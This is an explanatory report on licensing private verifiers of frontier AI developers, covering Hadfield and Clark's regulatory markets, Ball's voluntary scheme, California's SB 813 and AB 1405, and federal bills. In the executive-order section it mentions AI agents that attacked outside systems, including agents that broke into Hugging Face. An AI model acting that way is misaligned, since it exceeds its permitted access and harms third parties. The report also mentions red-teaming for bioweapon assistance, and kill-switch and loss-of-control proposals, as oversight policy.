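# Licensed private verifiers and regulatory markets for frontier AI companies

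## What a licensed private verifier is and why governments might want one

A licensed private verifier is a company or nonprofit that a government has approved to check whether AI developers meet safety standards. In most designs, the developer pays for the check, and the government reviews the verifier's work and can withdraw its approval. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Dean Ball, a policy writer, published a voluntary version in 2025, and legislators in California, Connecticut and Congress have since considered similar schemes.

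Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California already places some duties on them through SB 53, a 2025 law summarized by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, a written account of how it manages the dangers of its most capable models. That framework must explain how the company has incorporated national standards, international standards and industry best practice. Companies and members of the public can report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general enforce civil penalties. Three states now have statutes on frontier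 safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the American advocacy group ARI.

The governor's summary describes no requirement for anyone outside the company to check that it follows its framework. The attorney general can act on a breach only after someone notices it. A whistleblower might do so, but a licensed verifier would be responsible for looking for breaches.

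### How the three-party model works

In the design that Hadfield and Clark call a regulatory market, private bodies stand between the government and the companies it wants to regulate, and sell regulation as a service. Hadfield and Clark call these bodies private regulators. American bills have used the terms multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) and, more recently, independent verification organization (IVO). This report uses "verifier" for all of them, meaning a private body that assesses AI developers against safety standards. The supervising agency is the public body that licenses verifiers, checks them and can remove them.

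Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give the fullest account of the steps.

1. The government states the results it wants. A rule of this kind is an outcome standard: it fixes the result and leaves the method open. It can be a number, such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private bodies apply for licenses. Each has to show that its way of regulating achieves the government's outcomes, and the agency licenses several so that they compete.
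3. The law obliges every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed verifier. The company picks which one, and may switch.
4. The verifier translates the outcomes into technical requirements and monitors its clients against them. Its power comes partly from the contract with the client and partly from the government, which can authorize it to collect fines. A finding that a developer or model meets the standard is a certification.
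5. The agency audits the verifiers by measuring what happens among their clients. It can attach conditions to the license of a verifier that falls short, suspend it or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark want verifiers to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they achieve public goals, because the license is supposed to hold them all to the same minimum standard on those goals. This works only to the extent that the agency can measure whether those goals are met. Otherwise, a verifier can lower its costs by cutting corners in ways that don't affect any number the agency tracks.

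Their worked example for frontier models concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer, whether its models are closed or open, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what harmful help it will give. An expert group inside the licensing agency decides which red-teamers qualify. It starts from the general principle that a red-teamer's work must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot turn the model into a real help to non-state actors who want to make listed toxins. The group decides what "high confidence" means, revisits the question often in the early years, and adds metrics as the science improves.

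The example also shows a weakness in the outcome standard. An agency can count road accidents and trace them to the verifier whose clients caused them. It has no comparable way to count bioweapon attacks that a good verifier prevented, so the expert group ends up judging each red-teamer's methods. For rare catastrophes, the outcome standard probably reverts to a standard for testing.

### Why not an agency, the industry or an ordinary auditor

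Hadfield and Clark object to the alternative, an agency that writes the rules and inspects the companies itself, because they think legislatures and regulators cannot turn legal demands into technical requirements quickly enough. They call this the technical deficit. They point out that governments still have no operational standard for what makes an AI system unbiased, explainable or robust. They also don't think hiring engineers into government would fix this, since public employees lack the incentives and backing to invent new regulatory tools.

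Hadfield and Clark assert more than they show here, and their own article contains some evidence against their claim. A standards body authorized by the Chinese government turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into concrete tests within about a year. The tests use question banks of set sizes and require a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark attribute China's speed partly to a one-party state's freedom to intervene, and they caution that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the quality or cost of the systems. Still, it does not seem to take a competitive market to write technical requirements quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the more practical objection that, with roughly five frontier labs to assess, a government-run assessment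 could be faster and more independent than a private sector that someone must build from scratch.

Self-regulation has the opposite weakness. The companies know their systems best, but voters cannot remove them, and many decisions about AI go beyond engineering, such as how much risk to public health to accept for faster innovation. Hadfield and Clark say that leaving such trade-offs to private actors creates a democratic deficit. They make the same criticism of the industry bodies that write voluntary technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the main international standards for managing AI, calls for businesses to set AI objectives and assess impacts but leaves the technical detail to them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the same organization, under a license that forbade them to share the texts. They accept private standards where everyone agrees on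 the goal, citing the boiler rules that a private institute wrote in 1836 to stop riverboats from exploding, but they expect no such agreement on AI.

An ordinary audit also differs from licensed verification. AI developers already hire outsiders to test their models, including the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, and in 2023 Anthropic retained the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. These evaluators may be as skilled as licensed verifiers, but the client decides whether to commission the work and on what terms, and no public body sets the standard for passing or can bar an evaluator from the business for being too lenient. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, presents the firm Armilla AI's evaluation of a Canadian telecom company's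 customer-service chatbot as an application of "core elements" of regulatory markets. The institute mentions no license or state-set outcome in that project, so it is better described as an ordinary commissioned evaluation.

The argument for a market of verifiers, rather than one well-funded licensed body, is that a market would attract investment. Companies and investors spend huge sums on making AI more capable and very little on tools for controlling it. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 Georgetown University estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. If the law guarantees customers for such tools, they argue, investors will fund several competing approaches and engineers will leave AI companies to build them. Their best precedent is financial compliance software. After the 2008 crisis, governments imposed many new reporting and testing duties on banks, and private vendors met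 the demand with automated systems. This shows that compulsory rules can create a market in compliance tools. But those vendors were putting existing legal requirements into code, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, whereas an AI verifier would have to work out the requirements itself.

### What the market needs in order to work

Verifiers can compete only if there are enough clients. Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies build a given type of AI, the field can hardly support several verifiers, because each verifier must have more than one client and be at risk of losing some. Frontier AI is close to that limit. If five labs hire one verifier each, and a verifier needs at least two clients to survive, the market can support only two verifiers. Their preferred remedy is to license the same verifiers in many countries, which would enlarge the market. This probably helps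 more in their example of facial recognition, which has many vendors, than at the frontier, where the same few companies sell everywhere. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of the scheme, does not specify how many verifiers there would be. Staff might leave AI companies to found new verifiers, or existing institutions might divide the market.

A market with enough clients can still go wrong if one verifier dominates, if switching costs too much, or if the verifiers collude. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark suggest competition law, caps on market share and rules that make switching easy. They worry more about independence, because a verifier that depends on AI companies for its income may help them cheat. Their safeguard is an agency that measures results and can credibly threaten to revoke licenses. They also expect rival verifiers to expose some cheating.

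They also claim that licensing would reduce the agency's work, because it would oversee perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of what might be a thousand companies. That is a real gain for AI in hiring or banking, but it mostly disappears at the frontier, where there are hardly more companies than there would be verifiers.

Above all, governments have to pay for the oversight. Hadfield and Clark draw this warning from two failures. Before 2008, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. Boeing certified much of its own work, and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of the 737 MAX was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had said repeatedly before the crashes. The opposite danger is that legislators may start dictating technical details themselves after a highly visible accident, and companies that expect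 this have less reason to cooperate with a verifier.

### How the proposal changed between 2019 and 2026

The 2019 paper appeared a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. It proposed a global market for AI safety, and its worked example was protecting commercial drones from adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Hadfield and Clark's 2023 preprint, *Regulatory Markets*, widened the subject from safety to AI governance in general and organized the case around the technical and democratic deficits. The 2026 version in the law journal *Jurimetrics* added the red-teaming example and a discussion of China.

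The diagnosis also softened. The 2023 paper said that legislatures and regulators lack the specialized knowledge to regulate AI, while the 2026 article put more emphasis on speed and on the difficulty of controlling AI through the text of statutes and court decisions. The 2026 article is also more open about drawbacks. It concedes that the supervising agency will need more technical experts of its own, so the scheme reduces the hiring problem that motivated it but doesn't eliminate it. It adds that new actors and processes could make regulation more opaque and easier to exploit, and that no design can make up for a government unwilling to regulate. Both revisions kept the requirement that companies buy a verifier's services.

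The 2023 preprint discloses that Hadfield was then a senior policy adviser to OpenAI and that Clark was a founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies the scheme would regulate.

### Ball's private governance and Fathom's model bill

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the three parties but lets developers choose whether to be overseen by a private body. The body certifies that a participating developer meets a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer is protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages over harm) when customers misuse its models. Lawyers call this a safe harbor, meaning legal protection that a company gets by meeting a stated condition, in this case certification.

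Ball sets limits on the protection in *Putting Private Governance into Action*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. The private body can take it away from a developer that breaks the rules, and the government can revoke the license of a body that ignores violations. A developer can leave the scheme at any time, but it then loses the protection.

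Ball calls this "all upside" from a developer's perspective, and legislators might find it easier to pass. In Hadfield and Clark's market, a developer that finds every verifier too strict must still hire one, but under Ball's scheme it can hire none and risk being sued. Verifiers can therefore be only as strict as developers' fear of lawsuits allows. A critic writing in The Dispatch argues that liability has to stay severe enough to push companies into the scheme, which makes any reform of liability law counterproductive. The critic also fears that governments that hand oversight to private bodies will stop trying to understand the technology, a worry that applies to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version as well.

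The two designs also differ in scope. Ball's covers only frontier software, excluding self-driving cars and robots, while Hadfield and Clark's is meant for most of the economy. Ball would oversee the company as a whole because developers update their models almost weekly, and a legal threshold based on a single model's features soon goes out of date. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of Ball's plan on the forum LessWrong, describes a government commission that would license bodies with technical and legal credibility and demonstrated independence from industry. Those bodies would publish their own standards and audit each developer about once a year. Hadfield and Clark would instead require applicants for a license to prove that their methods achieve outcomes the government has chosen.

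Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned his version into model legislation, a template for legislatures to adapt. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, describes what these schemes have in common: the state sets safety outcomes and licenses IVOs, which compete to certify that developers meet them. On that description, Fathom's template takes the idea of state-set outcomes from Hadfield and Clark and voluntary participation from Ball. Fathom backed California's SB 813, whose early versions offered certified developers protection from tort suits. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, which reached the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs.

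### The design tasks

In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute brought together 33 experts to work out what regulatory markets still lacked. The institute reports that the experts found the foundations in place but three things missing: government capacity, market infrastructure such as licensing systems and insurance, and pilot projects.

A law that licenses private verifiers must divide the writing of standards between the state and the verifiers. In the United States, this division is also a constitutional question, because the private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power a legislature can give to private parties. The law must also specify what a body has to prove to get a license, who picks the verifier for each developer, and who pays the fee, since a verifier whose client can fire it has a reason to be lenient.

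If participation is voluntary, developers need a reason to take part, such as a full safe harbor. A milder reward is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes something in the developer's favor, such as reasonable care, until the other side disproves it. Any such reward creates a risk of adverse selection, in which the scheme tends to attract the participants who least deserve its benefits.

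The supervising agency needs a way to check whether certifications are reliable. It could order a backcheck, in which someone else repeats part of a verifier's work to test whether it was done honestly and competently. The agency also needs the power to suspend or remove a verifier that fails, and a rule for what happens to the certifications that verifier has already issued.

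## Bills and laws to license verifiers, 2025 to December 2026

Lawmakers have answered these design questions in different ways, even across versions of a single bill, California's SB 813. The March 2025 version would have shielded certified developers from nearly all injury lawsuits. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates an official credential for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Mandatory licensed verification has only been proposed so far, chiefly in the FRONTIER Act in Congress and in recommendations that a California state agency issued in November 2026.

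### The liability shield of 2025

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In March 2025 its author, Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a scheme for licensing verifiers, which the bill then called MROs. The Attorney General would license at least one MRO for three years at a time, based on a plan that the applicant wrote and the Attorney General could not change.

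Developers could choose whether to seek certification from an MRO. A developer whose model was certified at the time of the harm could use the certificate as a defense against any claim for injury or property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally.

Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation, sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is the outside group that promotes a bill, and the legislator who carries it is called the author. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, records Fathom's estimate that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become MROs. Fathom counted itself among them, so it hoped to hold a license under the bill it sponsored.

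Besides Fathom, 21 individuals supported the bill. The opposition brought together groups that want more regulation of technology companies and groups that usually want less:

- The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts can already take a company's compliance with good safety standards into account. If an MRO's standards turned out to be poor, they saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims.
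- A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute asked the legislature to drop the shield and simply require developers to submit to regulation.
- The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose MROs. It also complained that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined.
- TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the state to work through established standards bodies and feared that MROs would leave industry out.

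On liability, the committee's staff largely agreed with the consumer groups. They noted that the shield protected anyone who used a certified model, including businesses that had bought it. A company could notice serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software, put the cars on the road anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. The staff also compared SB 813 with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. They wrote that SB 1047 would have set a minimum for developers' precautions, while SB 813 would set a maximum, because a certified developer had little reason to do more than was needed to keep its certificate.

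McNerney agreed to amendments, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. The amended May version replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and it no longer protected the developer's customers. It also made clear that MROs would certify particular models and applications, not whole companies. The Attorney General would set minimum requirements for MROs' plans and write rules on their conflicts of interest, and could charge fees to cover the cost.

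### The state commission of 2026

The version of January 5, 2026, also dropped the presumption. It renamed the verifiers IVOs and gave the power to license them to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission within the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department. This addressed the Chamber of Commerce's objection to the Attorney General's role. The summary that senators received before their vote, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), gives no reason for dropping the presumption. Its section on costs still assumes that the courts would have to apply one.

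Without the presumption, a certificate offered developers little beyond a better reputation. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it contained a legal shield, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives." The Abundance Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined the opponents by late January. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 and sent it to the Assembly.

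McNerney then partnered with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had her own bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, and chaired the Assembly committee that would hear his. By June 16, SB 813 provided for a seven-member commission in a different agency, and the commission itself would publish two tiers of safety standards. Registered auditors would check whether a system met the minimum that state law required, and IVOs would judge whether it went substantially beyond that minimum. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the IVOs as "effectively super-auditors" in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

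By the hearing on July 1, the bill had gained support from the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy, Children Now and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. The consumer attorneys and the children's advocates were no longer listed as opponents, presumably because the bill no longer took away anyone's right to sue. The remaining opponents were business groups. No frontier developer was listed as a supporter or an opponent.

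The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advisory or would in effect bind companies without the usual rulemaking procedures. TechNet warned of conflicting state definitions of good practice. The committee's staff thought the bill's author might fold the commission more fully into its parent agency or leave the drafting to working groups.

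### What California enacted

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, has no commission and no tiers of standards, although the summary at the top of that page still describes the abandoned commission. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs and to develop procedures for suspending or removing them. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding or governance that bears on its independence.

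The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. It also gives IVOs no power to certify a model. The only remaining liability provision makes a completed audit relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm.

The published analyses explain the removal of the liability shield better than the removal of the commission. The Judiciary Committee's staff and consumer groups attacked the shield, McNerney weakened it to get the bill through committee, and the next version omitted it. The commission was removed after the Chamber of Commerce questioned its competence, and the final law uses an existing agency and working groups, much as the Assembly committee's staff had suggested. The Chamber's criticism is a likely cause, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it. The change made the bill easier to pass. On August 30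 the Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 37–0.

California's earlier attempts to require audits help explain why legislators settled for so little. Drafts of SB 53 and of at least three other AI bills would have required independent audits of developers, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. In a letter against AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent." They said auditors needed credentials, professional standards and legal accountability before anyone could rely on them. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit. On that reasoning, it made sense to create a credential first and require its use later. But the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet also opposed SB 813, which was meant to create one, so their objections probably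 went beyond the lack of a credential.

The enacted law sets a date for publishing the criteria but not for licensing the first IVO. It also provides no money, and it drops the commission's power to charge IVOs fees, which was in the January version. Hadfield and Clark's main condition for a working market was that governments pay for the oversight.

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813, which creates a status that auditors may choose to seek. AB 1405 instead requires anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the Government Operations Agency from January 1, 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An earlier draft of AB 1405, which LegiPlex summarizes, would have started enrollment two years sooner.

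To register under AB 1405, an auditor must describe its services, list its certifications and the laws under which it audits, and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognized standards. Based on these requirements, registration identifies auditors to the state but does not test their competence. The bill also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning to an audit anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject being audited. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

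A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This clearly includes checking whether a developer has the safety procedures that SB 53 requires. It is less clear whether it includes the tests that a nonprofit such as METR runs to find out what a new model can do. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But under another clause, an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. The agency will have to decide whether an organization that only tests models can become an IVO. This matters for frontier AI because testing dangerous capabilities takes different skills from reviewing paperwork.

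### Newsom's executive order

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 because he had decided that their timetable was too slow. The order followed a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) cites a spring survey by the Carnegie Endowment in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

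The order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its application requirements and criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. The agency must also finish key work to prepare the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from working.

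Newsom also asked for expert advice, by November 16, 2026, on whether to go beyond the new laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists four proposals for the experts to consider:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits
- requiring outside verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file with the state
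- requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models, with an IVO checking continually that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control over an AI system

Three of the four would give IVOs compulsory work, although the state had not yet licensed one or decided what an applicant must show.

### The November 2026 report

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Hadfield, the former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

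The agency recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors and, in an emergency, order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

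The report proposes that California license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical competence. It also recommends that the state consider assigning a verifier to each evaluation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the legislature agreed, California would move from Ball's voluntary scheme to the compulsory one that Hadfield and Clark proposed. State assignment would go further than their proposal by taking the choice of verifier away from the company.

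The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service, so the surcharge, as CalMatters describes it, would not pay for the staff who have to check the verifiers. Other recommendations would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

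None of this is legally binding yet. Legislators could introduce new bills from December 7. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any that pass. Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, but that is weak evidence of his views on compulsory verification.

### Other states

Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. It doesn't provide for the state to license the auditors, whereas California provides for licenses but doesn't require developers to use a licensed verifier. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. State officials can obtain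 the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

Other states have been more tentative. In opposing SB 813, TechNet cited an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a Connecticut pilot program under SB 5 that allows up to five IVOs. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of IVOs.

### The two federal texts

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would both license verifiers and require large developers to hire them. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's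 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with their developers, would license the verifiers. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years, so it addresses the cost of oversight more directly than SB 813 does.

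*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the draft, accepted opt-in markets for everyday harms, such as unreliable business software, but argued that catastrophic risks are "too consequential to leave optional." Anthropic, a leading developer, had reached a similar view. In 2024 it wrote that a third-party testing regime would need years of experimentation before anyone knew what to require. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, and the company urged governments to explore licensing the evaluators.

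Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft among several bills. Its rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23 with two Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), creates two levels of outside review:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must hire an independent auditor annually to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license.
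- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also submit to assessment by a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the company's risk controls are good enough.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. The higher threshold limits licensed verification to the companies most able to afford it. It also leaves verifiers with very few clients, and Hadfield and Clark doubted that several verifiers could survive under that condition.

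Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an earlier Fathom article from 2026, had described verification as something AI companies opt into in return for trust and legal clarity, so Fathom has backed both voluntary and compulsory verification. In its statement on the bill, Fathom (2026) asked for stronger powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) said the bill improved on the prior proposal but needed critical changes.

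The table compares the versions of SB 813 with the other main texts.

| Text | Who licenses verifiers | Must developers take part? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Attorney General | No; certification is a defense in injury suits | Amended after the hearing of April 29, 2025 |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Attorney General | No; certification creates a rebuttable presumption of due care | Replaced in January 2026 |
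| SB 813, January 2026 | New state commission | No | Passed the Senate 31–7 |
| SB 813, June 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | No | Rewritten before final passage |
| SB 813 as enacted (Chapter 179) | Government Operations Agency | No | Law since September 9, 2026; IVO criteria due May 1, 2027, under the executive order |
| AB 1405 | No license; auditors register with the same agency | No; registration binds auditors from January 1, 2029 | Law since September 9, 2026 |
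| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | State of California | Yes | Recommendations of November 18, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, an annual audit above $500 million in revenue | Passed the legislature in May 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, every six months above $500 million in revenue | Discussion draft of June 4, 2026, later divided into bills |
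| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, for very large frontier developers | In House committees since July 23, 2026 |

### Whether federal law would override the states

Both federal texts would preempt, or override, some state laws. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. Its audit requirements would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the labor federation AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that preemption would restrict state legislators. The Texas Republican Chip Roy also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation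 bill*.

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that place new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to a BillTrack50 summary. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and the safety of minors. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office has said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would come under federal control.

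SB 813 might survive the federal bill because it imposes no obligations on developers, and AB 1405 might because it regulates auditors. The compulsory verification that California's agency recommended in November would be much more vulnerable, since the federal bill targets that kind of state auditing duty. California could therefore end up licensing verifiers without the power to make frontier developers use them, although the IVOs it licenses might also apply for federal licenses.

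Congress had made little progress by the autumn. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that its sponsors might combine it with the rest of the package for a House vote in December. If the bill has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

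## Dividing the writing of standards between the state and the verifier

Before a verifier can check a developer, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which tests will show that a model stays within that limit. A law can leave both decisions to the verifier, keep both for the state, or split them. From most private to most public, the main arrangements are:

1. The verifier writes the whole standard, and the state approves or rejects its plan. The March 2025 version of SB 813 worked this way, as did Virginia's HB 797 in its original form. SB 813 as enacted is a looser version of the same arrangement.
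2. The state sets an outcome, and verifiers choose the methods. This is Hadfield and Clark's design, and the baseline that California's Government Operations Agency proposed in November 2026 comes close to it.
3. The state sets a floor, and verifiers add to it. The Assembly's 2026 version of SB 813 had two levels of standards that resemble this, except that a state commission would have published the upper level too.
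4. The state writes the tests as well, and verifiers only run them. None of the American texts goes this far. China's rules on generative AI, with their question banks and required refusal rates, show what tests written by a state look like.

### Standards written by the verifier

The March 2025 bill left nearly everything to the applicant. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), a body that wanted a license as an MRO had to submit a plan covering ten matters:

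- how it would audit models and applications to verify that developers took heightened care and followed best practices before and after release
- how it would deal with cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or leave their developer's systems
- how developers would tell it about risks, incidents and their efforts to reduce risk
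- what a certificate would cover, how long it would last, and how big an update would require a new one
- what data it would collect for public reporting, and how it would protect trade secrets and avoid antitrust problems
- whether it would use outside security vendors, and how it would train and certify them
- how certified developers would protect whistleblowers
- what would happen if a developer stopped complying after certification
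- how it would report wider risks and benefits to society that its audits revealed
- how it would work with federal authorities and other states

The Attorney General then had to decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk." The bill did not define that phrase or require applicants to define it. One factor was whether the applicant had an adequate plan "to develop measurable standards," so a verifier could apparently get its license before it had written any.

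The bill required a licensed verifier to carry out its plan and had no procedure for amending that plan during the three-year license, though the bill's opening findings called this model "agile." The Attorney General could revoke the license if technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), which later became a bill for a study, originally dealt with both gaps. The original bill required an applicant to name each risk it wanted to verify and to propose, for each one, a definition of acceptable risk, measurable metrics, target levels with supporting data, and a procedure for checking results over time. The state's information technology agency would license the applicant only for the risks that its plan handled adequately. A licensed verifier could then update its benchmarks, audit methods and technical requirements, and the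 bill did not require the agency to approve the changes. That made the plan easier to keep current, but the standard in use could drift from the one the state had approved. Two verifiers could also hold licenses for the same risk with different definitions of acceptable risk.

SB 813 as enacted requires less of the state. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy, an applicant submits the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, but the agency does not have to find that they would keep risk at an acceptable level. The licensing criteria concern the verifier's expertise, staff and independence. The agency must consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with them, but no clause requires it to write safety standards for AI models.

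Other clauses nonetheless depend on such standards. The agency must consider failures to follow "appropriate standards" when it writes its procedures for suspending an IVO, and a court can treat an audit as relevant if the audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter." The law leaves the agency and its working groups to identify those standards. If they produce only general principles, verifiers and courts will have to work out the details.

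### Standards set by the state

Under the Assembly's June 2026 version of SB 813, a state commission would have written the standards and published them at two levels. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defines a "minimum compliance standard" as one that establishes whether a system meets the safety, efficacy, reliability and security requirements of California law. An "advanced safety standard" establishes whether the system substantially exceeds those requirements, uses emerging best practices and achieves "demonstrable outcomes." Independent experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

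Advanced standards had to cover foreseeable misuse, the adequacy of precautions, the need for monitoring after release, and whether the developer followed its own safety protocols. They also had to cover whether the system had reached a level of risk "appropriate" to its purpose, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. Committee amendments called for "objective and clearly defined criteria," but the bill set no limit on risk. The commission would have had to decide what level was appropriate, which the 2025 bill left to verifiers.

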